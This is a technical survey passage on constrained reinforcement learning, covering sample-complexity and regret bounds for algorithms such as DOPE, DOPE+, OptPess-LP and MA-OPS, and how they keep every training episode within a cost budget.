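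Vaswani and colleagues use a one-step example to show that this precision matters. One action has reward $H$ and cost $\tau+\zeta$, and the other has reward 0 and cost $\tau-\zeta$. The best policy takes each action half the time and earns $H/2$. With $H=10$ and $\zeta=0.5$, a learner that overestimates the lower-cost action's cost by 0.1 takes that action 55.6% of the time and loses 0.56 in reward. With $\zeta=5$, the same error would lose only 0.05. If the learner instead underestimates the cost by 0.1 with $\zeta=0.5$, its policy exceeds the cost limit $\tau$ by 0.045 (own arithmetic).

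### How the online algorithm works

Liu, Li and Yang's algorithm combines a lower budget with a multiplier, but it changes the cost estimates in the opposite direction from a pessimistic planner. Since training episodes may be unsafe, it can make little-tried actions look cheap as well as rewarding, so that it explores them. Each episode goes as follows:

1. Add a bonus to each estimated reward and subtract one from each cost. The bonuses shrink as the number of visits grows.
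2. Set the planner's budget to $\tau-\Delta$ with $\Delta=\zeta\varepsilon/(2H)$ for strict feasibility, or to $\tau+\varepsilon/2$ for relaxed feasibility.
3. Run many rounds of planning and multiplier updates, and form the mixture of the resulting policies.
4. Run that mixture for one episode, and refit the transition model whenever the visit count of some state-action pair has doubled.

After $K$ episodes, the algorithm returns a mixture of all the policies it ran. The adjusted estimates understate cost by a total that grows only as $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$, while the lower budget leaves a margin of $\Delta$ in every episode. The average cost over all episodes is therefore within the original budget once $K$ reaches about $SAH^3/\Delta^2$, which is again the strict rate.

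An operator can't use these rates to work out how many episodes are needed, because the constants are large. The main term of the bonus is $460/9$ times the standard deviation of the next state's value, times the square root of the ratio of a logarithm to the visit count. With ten states, four actions, ten steps, ten million episodes, $\delta=0.05$ and a standard deviation of 1, a state-action pair needs about 128,000 visits before this term falls to 1 (own arithmetic).

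Planning also takes a lot of computation. For strict feasibility, step 3 takes on the order of $H^6/(\zeta^4\varepsilon^2)$ rounds, or 16 million with $H=10$, $\zeta=0.5$ and $\varepsilon=1$, ignoring constants (own arithmetic). Solving the linear program directly would avoid these rounds, but Liu, Li and Yang explain that the resulting policy would depend on the estimates at every step at once, which leads to weaker bounds.

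### From 2020 to the current bounds

HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2020) covered only relaxed feasibility. An estimated problem can be infeasible even when the true one is feasible, so their planner searches over both policies and the models in the confidence set, and accepts a policy if it meets the budget under the most favourable model. This keeps the planner's problem feasible with high probability, but the returned policy may exceed the budget in the true problem by up to $\varepsilon$.

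Covering all policies at once puts a factor of $S^2$ in the earlier bounds, which Vaswani and colleagues reduced to $S$ using the multiplier $\lambda$. For a fixed $\lambda$, the planner solves an ordinary problem without a budget, so the sharper analysis based on the Bellman equations applies. They round $\lambda$ to a finite grid so that the union bound only has to cover the grid. They also add small random amounts to the rewards so that each state has a clear best action. Their data come from a generative model, a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action the learner chooses.

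*Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (Liu, Yang and Vaswani, 2025) separates the safety argument from the learning method. If $f$ bounds the error of both the planner and the cost estimates, planning with a budget of $\tau-4f$ gives a safe policy whenever $f\le\zeta/6$, and the loss in reward is at most $16Hf/\zeta$. With $H=10$ and $\zeta=0.5$, an error of 0.05 is small enough for safety, but the bound on lost reward is 16, more than any policy can earn. Reducing that bound to 1 requires an error of about 0.003 (own arithmetic). Guaranteeing safety can therefore take much less data than guaranteeing a reward close to the best possible.

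In the table, $H$ stands for $1/(1-\gamma)$ in discounted problems. Constants and logarithms are left out.

| Work | Setting | Relaxed | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues | Episodes, same transitions at every step, generative model | $S^2AH^3/\varepsilon^2$ samples | Not covered |
| HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues | Episodes, same transitions at every step, online | $S^2AH^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes | Not covered |
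| Vaswani and colleagues | Discounted, generative model | $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ samples | $SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ samples |
| Liu, Yang and Vaswani | Discounted, generative model, no fitted transition model | $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ samples | $SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ samples |
| Liu, Li and Yang | Episodes, transitions vary by step, online | $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes | $SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ episodes |

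When the transitions are the same at every step, each visit to a state-action pair provides information about all the steps, so the lower power of $H$ in the second row doesn't mean that the older method is better.

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (Wei, Li and Yang, 2025) studies processes that never end, with reward and cost measured as long-run averages per step. Two other quantities replace the horizon. The bias span $M$ measures how much the starting state can change the total reward, relative to the long-run average. The transient time $B$ bounds how long a policy takes to settle into the states it will keep visiting. Relaxed feasibility takes about $SA(B+M)/\varepsilon^2$ samples, and strict feasibility takes about $SA(B+M)/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$, which is $1/\zeta^2$ times as many. This factor agrees with the episodic result once the margin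 is expressed per step. For example, a margin of 0.5 over ten steps is 0.05 per step, so strict feasibility takes about $1/0.05^2 = 400$ times as many samples (own arithmetic).

The upper bounds require a condition on how much values vary from step to step. In addition, the guarantee is for a policy drawn once and followed forever, so the concern about installing one policy from a mixture applies to every run.

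In *Confident Natural Policy Gradient for Local Planning in q_π-realizable Constrained MDPs*, Tian, Yang and Szepesvári (2024) obtained strict feasibility beyond the tabular setting, for large state spaces described by $d$ features. Their learner can restart the simulator only from states it has already visited, and the number of queries grows as $1/\varepsilon^3$ times a polynomial in $d$.

### What the lower bounds cover

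Omar Darwiche Domingues and colleagues (2021) proved that online learning without a budget requires on the order of $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes in the worst case. This lower bound also applies to learning with a budget under relaxed feasibility, because a budget of $H$ rules out no policy. It matches the upper bound up to logarithmic factors, so to that precision, learning with a budget is no harder than learning without one if small violations are acceptable.

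Vaswani and colleagues proved a lower bound of $SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ samples for strict feasibility in discounted problems with a generative model. Liu, Li and Yang note that a generative model can simulate online episodes, so an online learner can't do better. They also convert the bound to episodes in a single sentence. That step needs care because an episode contains $H$ transitions, so the same formula in episodes means $H$ times as much data. The extra factor is plausible when the transitions change from step to step. It also appears without a budget, where the lower bounds are $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ samples in the discounted case and the same number of episodes in the episodic case.

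The evidence is less complete in the average-reward case. Wei and colleagues prove the part of the lower bound involving $M$ for all algorithms, but the part involving $B$ only for algorithms that sample all state-action pairs equally often.

### Does the algorithm have to know the Slater constant?

The strict versions of these algorithms use $\zeta$ to set both $\Delta$ and the cap on the multiplier. Liu, Li and Yang list $\zeta$ as an input. Liu, Yang and Vaswani use $\zeta$ for the cap even in the relaxed case. The relaxed settings in Vaswani and colleagues and in Liu, Li and Yang don't depend on it.

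Wei and colleagues require only a positive lower bound on $\zeta$, and underestimating it is generally safer. An underestimate makes $\Delta$ smaller and the cap higher, so the learner needs more data, but the guarantee still holds. If the value is too high, the cap can fall below the optimal multiplier, and the safety proof fails. Vaswani and colleagues set the cap at twice their bound on the optimal multiplier, so the cap stays high enough even if $\zeta$ is overestimated by up to a factor of two.

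Any policy with a certified margin gives such a lower bound, since $\zeta$ is the largest margin any policy achieves. For example, if a baseline's cost is known to be at most $\overline C$, then $\zeta\ge\tau-\overline C$. The number of episodes required scales as one over the square of the lower bound, so a bound ten times too low requires a hundred times as many episodes.

Vaswani and colleagues also show how to estimate $\zeta$ with a generative model. The learner ignores reward and looks for the lowest possible cost:

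1. Start with an accuracy of $H$.
2. Collect enough samples to estimate the lowest cost of any policy to that accuracy.
3. If the estimate differs from the budget by at least nine times the accuracy, stop and use the difference as the estimate of $\zeta$. Otherwise, halve the accuracy and return to step 2.

With high probability, the estimate is within 20% of $\zeta$ after about $SAH^3/\zeta^2$ samples. This is $\varepsilon^2/H^2$ times the strict rate, or 1% of it when $\varepsilon=1$ and $H=10$ (own arithmetic). The stopping test uses the absolute difference and assumes the problem is feasible, so an operator should check that the estimated lowest cost is below the budget. If $\zeta$ is zero, the procedure may never stop.

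An operator who has no estimate of $\zeta$ can still aim for safety by running a relaxed algorithm with a budget of $\tau-\Delta$ and an accuracy of $\Delta$, as in the derivation above. The returned policy is safe with high probability as long as $\Delta\le\zeta$, but the operator doesn't know how much reward this approach gives up. If $\Delta$ exceeds $\zeta$, the theorem doesn't apply, so the policy should pass a test on fresh data before anyone uses it.

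### Violations during training

None of these guarantees covers the episodes in which the learner collects its data. With a generative model, even the returned policy is guaranteed to be safe only in the simulator, which may differ from the real environment.

HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues acknowledge that their online learner breaks the constraints while it learns. Their online theorem limits the number of episodes in which the policy misses the relaxed target, but not how far the policy exceeds the budget in those episodes. In their gridworld experiments, averaged over 25 runs, the online learner had smaller violations than the one that sampled all state-action pairs equally, because it concentrated on the pairs that mattered. One test set the budget for entering a bad state to zero. No policy can have a safety margin in that case, so these methods could guarantee at most relaxed feasibility.

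Liu, Li and Yang bound only the soft violation during training. For strict feasibility, this violation is at most of order $\sqrt{SAH^3K}-K\Delta$ after $K$ episodes. With ten states, four actions, ten steps, $\varepsilon=1$ and $\zeta=0.5$, $\Delta$ is 0.025. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound rises to 400,000 units of cost after 16 million episodes and returns to zero only after 64 million (own arithmetic). The true violation may be much smaller, but the theorem doesn't rule out a long unsafe period. The early policies also remain in the returned mixture, which meets the budget only because later policies compensate for them.

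## Keeping every training episode safe from a known safe policy

A robot that learns in a working warehouse has to be safe during training as well as afterwards. If the operator already has a strictly safe baseline, the learner can start from it and keep the expected cost of every later episode within budget, with high probability. The price is lost reward. Regret measures it as the total shortfall against the best safe policy $\pi^*$:

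$$\mathrm{Regret}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(V_r^{\pi^*}-V_r^{\pi_k}\big).$$

If regret grows as $\sqrt K$, the average loss per episode shrinks as $1/\sqrt K$.

### Optimism without safety

This line of work begins with the two linear-programming algorithms of Efroni and colleagues (2020). OptCMDP searches the confidence set for the model and policy with the highest predicted reward. OptCMDP-bonus plans in the fitted model after raising the estimated reward of state-action pairs with few visits. Both algorithms encourage exploration, but neither is cautious about cost, so their hard violation, like their regret, grows as $\sqrt K$.

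Later papers quote these bounds with different powers of $S$. Liu and colleagues write $H^2\sqrt{S^3AK}$, whereas Yu and colleagues write $H^2\sqrt{S^2AK}$, as do Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021) in *DOPE*. The original bound contains $\mathcal N$, the number of transitions with non-zero probability. Liu and colleagues replace $\mathcal N$ with $S^2A$, the number of combinations of state, action and next state. But the error at one state-action pair depends only on that pair's own next states, of which there are at most $S$.

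A derivation in Bura and colleagues' appendix supports the smaller power of $S$. Summing the errors over a pair's next states gives a factor of $\sqrt S$, summing $1/\sqrt N$ over all steps and episodes gives $\sqrt{SAH^2K}$, and the remaining cost gives a factor of $H$. The product is $H^2\sqrt{S^2AK}$. The two versions therefore seem to describe the same result, one more loosely. With ten states they differ by a factor of about 3.2 (own arithmetic).

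### The common procedure

Let $m=\tau-c_b$ be the baseline's safety margin. The operator supplies the baseline, its cost $c_b$, the budget, $\delta$ and the number of episodes. Each episode $k$ then goes as follows:

1. Compute the estimates $\hat P$, $\hat r$ and $\hat c$ and the confidence set from the counts so far.
2. Add a cost bonus $B_k$ to each estimated cost, large enough to cover errors in both the costs and the transitions. Add a larger bonus to each estimated reward.
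3. Look for the policy with the highest raised reward among those whose raised cost is at most $\tau$.
4. If no policy qualifies, run the baseline. Otherwise, run the solution.
5. Add the episode to the counts.

The published algorithms differ in how they decide when to leave the baseline. Liu and colleagues' OptPess-LP checks a condition on the data before every episode. DOPE and its successor DOPE+ run the baseline for a number of episodes $K_0$ fixed in advance. Their theorems give $K_0$ only up to constant and logarithmic factors, so step 4 is easier to implement than a fixed $K_0$.

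In step 3, OptPess-LP plans in the fitted model. DOPE and DOPE+ let the planner choose any model in the confidence set together with the policy. This is still a linear program if the unknowns are $z_h(s,a,s')$, the probability of being in state $s$ at step $h$, taking action $a$ and moving to $s'$. The chosen transition probability must lie within its interval, which is a pair of linear conditions:

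$$\big(\hat P_h-\epsilon_h\big)(s'\mid s,a)\sum_{y}z_h(s,a,y)\;\le\; z_h(s,a,s')\;\le\;\big(\hat P_h+\epsilon_h\big)(s'\mid s,a)\sum_{y}z_h(s,a,y).$$

This extended program has $HS^2A$ unknowns instead of $HSA$. With ten states, four actions and ten steps, that is 4,000 instead of 400 (own arithmetic). The learner has to solve the program again before every episode.

### Why every executed policy is safe

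Suppose the true costs and transition probabilities stay within their intervals throughout training. The baseline episodes are safe by assumption. In any other episode, the planner has found a policy $\pi_k$ and a model $P_k$ in the confidence set with a pessimistic cost of at most $\tau$. The bound from the value difference lemma holds for every policy and every model in the set, so

$$V_c^{\pi_k}(P)\;\le\;V_{\hat c_k+B_k}^{\pi_k}(P_k)\;\le\;\tau.$$

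The same event covers all $K$ episodes, so the whole run is safe with at least the probability that the intervals hold.

The episode is safe even if the planner picks a model that underestimates the policy's cost, because the cost bonus covers the difference between any two models in the set. The proof also does not use the reward bonus or require $\pi_k$ to be the best solution. An operator can therefore shrink the reward bonus, stop the solver early or choose a policy for some other reason. The regret bound may then no longer hold, but the episode is still safe as long as the policy satisfies the pessimistic constraint.

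### Why pessimism alone can stop exploration

Suppose the delivery robot's baseline always takes the slow route, and the log holds enough runs to bring the baseline's pessimistic cost down to 0.12. The robot has never tried the fast route, so the planner assigns it a cost of 1, as if it always ended in a collision. With a budget of 0.2, the robot can still take the fast route with probability $0.08/0.88$, or one time in eleven, under the mixing formula.

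Without a reward bonus, the planner won't use this allowance, because the estimated reward of an untried action is zero and the slow route earns 0.4. The robot keeps taking the slow route, so the fast route's count stays at zero and its pessimistic cost never falls. Every episode earns 0.15 less than the best safe policy would, and regret grows in proportion to $K$. With a large enough reward bonus, the planner uses the whole allowance. After 1,100 episodes the robot has taken the fast route about 100 times, and the better cost estimate allows it to do so more often (own arithmetic).

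An excessive cost bonus can make the allowance tiny. The published cost bonuses have no upper limit, so an untried action can appear to cost far more than $H$. With a pessimistic cost of 100, the robot could take the fast route only once in about 1,250 episodes (own arithmetic). For OptPess-LP and DOPE, an implementer can cap $\hat c$ plus its own allowance at 1, and the transition part of the bonus at $H$, because the true values cannot exceed those limits (own derivation). Capping the DOPE+ bonus would need a new proof, because that bonus covers the total error over an episode rather than the error at each state-action pair.

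### How large the reward bonus has to be

The pessimistic constraint usually excludes $\pi^*$ at first, since $\pi^*$ may use the whole budget before the planner adds any bonus. The planner can still choose a mixture of $\pi^*$ and the baseline. Let $B(\pi)$ be an upper bound on how far the pessimistic cost of $\pi$ exceeds its true cost. If $\pi^*$ has weight $w$, the mixture satisfies the pessimistic constraint when

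$$(1-w)\big(c_b+B(\pi^b)\big)+w\big(\tau+B(\pi^*)\big)\le\tau,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad \frac{w}{1-w}\le\frac{m-B(\pi^b)}{B(\pi^*)}.$$

For exploration to work, this mixture must look at least as rewarding to the planner as $\pi^*$ really is. Suppose that, after covering errors in the reward estimates, the reward bonus adds $x$ times $B$. The requirement is

$$(1-w)\big(V_r^{\pi^b}+xB(\pi^b)\big)+w\big(V_r^{\pi^*}+xB(\pi^*)\big)\ge V_r^{\pi^*}.$$

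With the largest allowed $w$, the terms in $B$ combine into exactly $m$, and the requirement becomes

$$x\ge\frac{V_r^{\pi^*}-V_r^{\pi^b}}{m}.$$

The learner doesn't know the numerator, but the numerator cannot exceed $H$, so $x=H/m$ is always enough. Bura and colleagues use this argument to set the bonus in DOPE. A smaller margin makes the planner put more weight on the baseline, which lowers reward, so the bonus must be larger to compensate. With $H=10$, $H/m$ is 10 for a margin of 1 and 100 for a margin of 0.1.

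An operator who can bound the possible improvement over the baseline can use a smaller factor. The robot's general factor is $2/0.1=20$. No policy can earn more than 1 and the baseline earns 0.4, so a factor of $0.6/0.1=6$ is enough. The true improvement is 0.15, which would need a factor of only $0.15/0.1=1.5$ (own arithmetic).

The regret bounds follow from the same factor. Because the planner's raised reward is never below the true reward of $\pi^*$, the learner loses at most the amount by which the planner overestimates the policy it runs. That amount is mainly $H/m$ times the policy's expected cost bonus. If the cost bonus at a pair with $N$ visits is of order $b/\sqrt N$, the total over $K$ episodes is of order

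$$\frac{H}{m}\cdot b\cdot\sqrt{SAH^2K}.$$

To this order, the algorithms below differ only in $b$ (own derivation).

### OptPess-LP, DOPE and DOPE+

OptPess-LP uses a cost bonus of $(1+HS)\sqrt{Z/N}$, with $Z=\ln(16S^2AHK/\delta)$. The factor $S$ appears because the algorithm allows the same error for every next state, however unlikely. The reward bonus is $(1+4H/m)$ times as large. The learner runs the baseline until the baseline's own pessimistic cost falls below $(\tau+c_b)/2$, which leaves at least half the margin free for trying other policies. For a robot with $\tau=0.2$ and $c_b=0.1$, the learner switches once that cost falls below 0.15.

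DOPE uses an empirical Bernstein radius, which is narrower for unlikely next states. Its transition bonus is $H\sum_{s'}\epsilon_h(s'\mid s,a)$, which is of order $H\sqrt{S/N}$ because the estimated probabilities sum to one. Its regret bound is smaller than OptPess-LP's by a factor of $\sqrt S$. The narrower radius alone accounts for this factor (own derivation), although Bura and colleagues attribute the algorithm's success to double optimism, about both the model and the reward.

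DOPE+ uses the law of total variance to reduce the order of the main term from $H$ to $\sqrt H$. Its bonus also has other terms, one of which grows as $\sqrt K/N$.

The baseline phase lasts at most about $b^2SAH^2/m^2$ episodes. As long as the baseline itself fails the pessimistic constraint, its expected bonus exceeds $m$ in every episode, so the total bonus after $K_0$ such episodes exceeds $mK_0$. But that total grows only as $b\sqrt{SAH^2K_0}$, and combining the two bounds gives the limit on $K_0$.

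The table leaves out constants and logarithms. The last column gives the part of the regret bound that does not depend on $K$.

| Algorithm | Transition part of the cost bonus | Episodes on the baseline | Regret, leading term | Regret, fixed term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP, OptCMDP-bonus | None | None | $H^2S\sqrt{AK}$, with equal hard violation | Left out |
| OptPess-LP | $HS/\sqrt N$ | $H^4S^3A/m^2$ (own derivation) | $H^3\sqrt{S^3AK}/m$ | $H^5S^3A/\min\{m,m^2\}$ |
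| DOPE | $H\sqrt{S/N}$ | $H^4S^2A/m^2$ | $H^3S\sqrt{AK}/m$ | $H^9S^4A/m^2$ |
| DOPE+ | $\sqrt{HS/N}$ | $H^3S^2A/m^2$ | $H^{2.5}S\sqrt{AK}/m$ | $H^5S^3A/m^2$ |

The last three algorithms have zero hard violation with high probability. The stated failure probability is $\delta$ for OptPess-LP, $5\delta$ for DOPE and $14\delta$ for DOPE+.

With ten states, four actions, ten steps and a margin of 1, the baseline phases last about 40 million, 4 million and 400,000 episodes. Halving the margin quadruples all three. These figures ignore constants, which can make the phases longer. With its actual bonus, $K=10^9$ and $\delta=0.05$, OptPess-LP needs about 140 million visits to each state-action pair on the baseline's path before it switches from the baseline, even if its cost estimates are exact (own arithmetic).

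The fixed terms can also dominate the regret bound for many episodes. The statement of DOPE's theorem omits the term $H^9S^4A/m^2$, which appears at the end of the proof. In the same example, this term is $4\times10^{13}$. Regret cannot exceed $HK$, so the bound is uninformative until training has run for about four trillion episodes. The corresponding figure for the fixed term of DOPE+ is 40 million episodes (own arithmetic). DOPE's term is probably this large more because the proof is loose than because the algorithm is slow, but the leading terms alone still give a poor estimate of the reward guaranteed over a run of realistic length.

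Even without a budget, worst-case regret is at least of order $H^{1.5}\sqrt{SAK}$, and this lower bound applies here too. The leading term of DOPE+'s regret bound is larger by a factor of $H\sqrt S/m$. If the margin $m$ is a fixed fraction of $H$, this factor is of order $\sqrt S$, so DOPE+ has the best possible dependence on the horizon.

### Two problems in DOPE's bonus

Yu and colleagues report a flaw in DOPE's cost bonus. The proof that the planner's problem remains solvable after the baseline phase assumes that the bonus at a state-action pair never rises as data accumulate. But the bonus depends on the estimated transition probabilities as well as the number of visits, so it can rise. If the first 10,000 visits to a pair all lead to the same next state and the next visit leads to a different one, the sum of square roots in the bonus's main term rises by about 1%. With ten states and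 a logarithm of 20, the whole bonus rises too (own arithmetic).

Their repair replaces the sum of the radii with an upper limit that depends only on the number of visits:

$$\sum_{s'}\epsilon_h(s'\mid s,a)\;\le\;2\sqrt{\frac{SL}{N_h(s,a)-1}}+\frac{14SL}{3\,(N_h(s,a)-1)},$$

with $L=\ln(HSAK/\delta)$. This limit can only fall. The price is a larger bonus at predictable pairs. If a pair always leads to the same next state, the main term is $\sqrt S$ times what it was before (own arithmetic). The flaw does not affect the safety proof, which never compares bonuses from different episodes. A learner that runs the baseline whenever the planner finds no solution stays safe with either bonus.

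The other problem is a factor of two in the bonus. Bura and colleagues multiply the summed radii by $H$, but Yu and colleagues quote the bonus with $2H$. The published safety proof assumes that the planner's transition probabilities differ from the true ones by at most $\epsilon$, but two models in the confidence set can differ by $2\epsilon$.

The factor $H$ is still large enough. Both sets of probabilities sum to one, so subtracting $H/2$ from every remaining cost does not change the error. The shifted costs lie between $-H/2$ and $H/2$, so the error is at most $\tfrac H2\cdot2\sum_{s'}\epsilon_h=H\sum_{s'}\epsilon_h$ (own derivation). A coefficient of $2H$ is therefore twice as large as safety requires.

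DOPE+ has a main coefficient of $8\sqrt H$, which is smaller than $H$ only for episodes longer than 64 steps. A coefficient of $2H$ would put that threshold at 16 steps (both thresholds are own arithmetic). For episodes shorter than 64 steps, an implementer may do better with DOPE's bonus, a coefficient of $H$ and the repair.

### What the experiments tested

Bura and colleagues compared DOPE with OptPess-LP and OptCMDP over 20 random runs in two environments. The first had three states in a circle, six steps and a budget of 3. In the second, a wireless base station streamed media to a device over ten steps. The learner had to keep the device's buffer from running empty, with a budget that allowed the faster service in half of the steps. The safe baseline policies used only 20% of the budget.

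DOPE and OptPess-LP never exceeded the budget, while OptCMDP exceeded it by a large amount. OptPess-LP kept using the baseline policy for long stretches, and its regret grew almost linearly with the number of episodes. DOPE's regret shifted to $\sqrt K$ growth much sooner. In the streaming environment, OptCMDP's regret shifted soonest because no safety requirement slowed its exploration.

They also varied the baseline and found that less conservative ones gave somewhat lower regret, even though the bounds grow as the margin shrinks. Each baseline was the best policy for its own smaller budget. The best achievable reward is a concave function of the budget, so each extra unit of budget adds no more reward than the one before. For such baselines, the ratio $(V_r^{\pi^*}-V_r^{\pi^b})/m$ therefore does not grow as the margin shrinks (own derivation). The bounds do not reflect this because they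 have $H$ in the numerator instead of the reward difference.

Yu and colleagues compared DOPE+ with DOPE in an environment with three states and two actions, using 200,000 episodes of 30 steps, $\delta=0.01$ and five random seeds. One action has zero reward and zero cost. The other has a cost of 1 and a reward of 1/3, 2/3 or 1 depending on the state, and is more likely to move the agent to the next state. The budget is 18 and the nominal baseline cost is 15, which leaves a margin of 3. DOPE+ had lower regret, and neither algorithm exceeded the budget.

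The regret plot starts each algorithm at the episode in which its planning problem first has a solution. It therefore omits the reward lost while running the baseline, which is one of the main drawbacks of these methods, and doesn't show for how many episodes each algorithm ran the baseline. At $H=30$, the main coefficient is about 44 for DOPE+, 60 for DOPE as Yu and colleagues quote it, and 30 for DOPE as published (own arithmetic). The result depends on which version of DOPE Yu and colleagues ran and on whether either algorithm used its published constants.

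The absence of violations is also weak evidence for the bonuses. A learner with far too large a bonus would also have no violations, and so would one that never left its baseline. In all three environments the cost depends only on the action, so there are no high-cost states for the transition bonus to guard against. A harder test would include a rare transition into a high-cost state, such as the delivery robot's crowded aisle.

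### Exploring before the reward is known

Reward-free exploration lets an operator collect data once and choose the task later. The learner first explores without seeing any reward, then has to find a near-optimal policy for whatever reward function the operator supplies. Ruiquan Huang, Jing Yang and Yingbin Liang (2022) added a safety constraint to the exploration phase in a framework called SWEET, short for "safe reward-free exploration".

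SWEET also starts from a known safe baseline policy. Among the policies that pass a pessimistic safety test, it runs the one for which its model is most uncertain. This uncertainty replaces the reward bonus and drives exploration when there is no reward to maximise. The exploration phase has zero violation with high probability. In the planning phase, the operator can add a new constraint as well as a new reward.

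The paper proves that the amount of data required matches that of unconstrained reward-free methods up to constant factors. This result concerns the accuracy of the final policy, so it does not count reward lost during exploration. It does not contradict the regret bounds above, which count the reward lost in every episode that the learner spends on a poor but safe policy.

### Large state spaces

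All the bounds described so far grow with the number of states. In 2025, Toshinori Kitamura and colleagues developed a method that satisfies the constraint in every episode for linear CMDPs, where rewards, costs and transitions are linear in a fixed list of features of each state-action pair. The method's regret still grows as $\sqrt K$, and its computing time doesn't depend on the number of states. Earlier methods for this setting either violated the constraint or needed exponential computing time.

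The algorithm must be given a strictly safe policy, as before, and also the feature map. The second requirement is strong because the safety proof relies on the linear model being correct. Estimating from counts in a tabular problem does not require this assumption.

### Changing rewards and a better baseline

An operator's priorities may change between episodes. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, let an adversary choose new rewards for every episode, while the transitions and the distribution of costs stay fixed. The learner sees rewards and costs only for the state-action pairs it visits. Regret is the difference between its total reward and that of the single safe policy that would have earned the most over the whole run.

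They build on S-OPS, an algorithm that Stradi and colleagues introduced in 2025. It has no separate baseline phase. Before each episode it chooses a promising candidate policy, which may be unsafe, and computes an upper bound $W$ on the candidate's cost. If $W$ exceeds the budget, the learner runs the baseline with probability

$$\lambda=\frac{W-\tau}{W-\bar c_b}$$

and the candidate otherwise, where $\bar c_b$ is a known upper bound on the baseline's cost. By the mixing argument, the episode's expected cost is then at most $\tau$. With a budget of 0.2, $\bar c_b=0.1$ and $W=0.5$, the robot would run the candidate in a quarter of its episodes. Since $W$ never exceeds $H$, the candidate always runs with probability at least $m/H$, where $m$ is now $\tau-\bar c_b$. The learner therefore collects data about new policies from the start.

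For margins below 1, Zuo and Stradi improve the regret bound for S-OPS from order $\sqrt K/m^2$ to $\sqrt K/m$. The earlier proof counted the full uncertainty about a candidate's cost, even in episodes where the learner was likely to run the baseline. The new proof weights that uncertainty by the probability of running the candidate.

They then remove most of the dependence on a poor baseline. The known margin $m$ may be much smaller than the Slater constant $\zeta$. Their algorithm MA-OPS first searches for a policy with a larger margin, ignoring reward:

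1. Using the lowest plausible costs and the most favourable model, find the policy with the largest apparent margin $\bar\zeta$. With high probability, $\bar\zeta\ge\zeta$.
2. If $m\ge\bar\zeta/2$, keep the current baseline and stop.
3. Compute a pessimistic margin for the new policy. If it is at least $\bar\zeta/2$, make this policy the new baseline and stop.
4. Otherwise, mix the new policy with the old baseline as in S-OPS. Run the mixture until the new policy has run once, update the estimates and return to step 1.

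Every episode of the search is safe, and the search ends with a baseline whose known margin is at least $\zeta/2$. MA-OPS then runs S-OPS from that baseline. Leaving out everything except $K$ and the margins, the regret is of order

$$\frac{\sqrt K}{\zeta}+\frac{1}{m\zeta}.$$

The small initial margin now affects only a term that does not grow with $K$. If $m=0.1$ and $\zeta=1$, the term that grows with $K$ is one tenth as large as under S-OPS.

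Zuo and Stradi also prove that no algorithm that is safe in every episode can improve on this dependence on $K$, $m$ and $\zeta$ by more than logarithmic factors. The one-off loss comes from an example in which one of two attractive actions has the large margin, but the learner doesn't know which. A policy that is safe in both cases can give the two actions a total probability of only about $m/\zeta$. Each trial of one of these actions provides information of order $\zeta^2$, so an episode provides about $m\zeta$, and the learner needs on the order of $1/(m\zeta)$ episodes to tell the two cases apart. The proof uses one-step problems with three actions, so it doesn't establish the best dependence on $S$, $A$ or $H$.

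If rewards are fixed, the DOPE+ bound still grows more slowly with the horizon. With $S$ states and $H$ steps, the leading terms are $H^{2.5}S\sqrt{AK}/m$ for DOPE+ and $H^3S\sqrt{AK}/\zeta$ for MA-OPS. MA-OPS has the smaller bound only when $\zeta/m$ exceeds $\sqrt H$, which is about 3.2 for ten steps (own arithmetic). Because the search ignores reward, an operator could in principle run it first and then start DOPE+ from the improved baseline.

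### Which inputs the safety guarantee depends on

Every method in this line needs a baseline that is within budget. In OptPess-LP, DOPE and DOPE+, the value entered for the baseline's cost, $c_b$, affects the reward bonus and the time of the switch, but the safety proof doesn't use it. If an operator enters 0.1 for a baseline that actually costs 0.15, with a budget of 0.2, the learner may explore too little or find no solution at the scheduled time. It stays safe as long as it falls back on the baseline when it finds no solution. Liu and colleagues state that OptPess-LP can also work when $c_b$ is unknown.

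S-OPS and MA-OPS need only an upper bound on the baseline's cost, but their safety depends on that bound being correct. With the same wrong value and a candidate that costs 0.5, S-OPS would run the baseline with probability 0.75, and the expected cost would be $0.75\times0.15+0.25\times0.5=0.2375$, which is over budget (own arithmetic). The input should therefore be a certified bound computed from the baseline's logged episodes, and the probability that this bound is wrong adds to the algorithm's own failure probability.

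The guarantee also depends on the number of episodes. The intervals in OptPess-LP, DOPE and DOPE+ cover only the $K$ episodes chosen at the start, so an operator who continues past $K$ no longer has the stated guarantee. Choosing a large $K$ has little effect in OptPess-LP and DOPE, where it appears only inside a logarithm. In DOPE+, a hundredfold increase in $K$ makes the $\sqrt K/N$ term of the bonus at least ten times larger for the same number of visits, which can keep the algorithm on the baseline for longer.

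## Starting without a known safe policy

All of these online algorithms start from a baseline policy known to be safe. An operator without one needs some other prior knowledge, even if the problem is known to be feasible.

### Why the first episode needs prior knowledge

In a problem with one state and one step, a learner chooses between two actions, $a$ and $b$. One action costs 1, the other costs 0, and the budget is 0.4. The learner knows all of this except which action costs 1. If it takes $a$ with probability $p$, its expected cost is $p$ if $a$ costs 1 and $1-p$ if $a$ costs 0. The policy is safe in the first case only if $p\le 0.4$, and in the second only if $p\ge 0.6$, so no policy is safe in both.

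Picking $p$ at random doesn't help. No policy is safe in both cases, so the learner's probabilities of picking a safe policy in each case add up to at most 1. Every learner therefore fails with probability at least 1/2 in at least one case, and none can guarantee a lower failure probability. With ten actions, only one of them free, the same argument raises this bound to 0.9 (own derivation).

Each case has a safe policy with a margin of 0.4. The learner knows that the Slater constant is 0.4, but it would also have to know which policy achieves it. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point for continuous states that nobody can certify any policy as safe without structural assumptions about the unknown dynamics.

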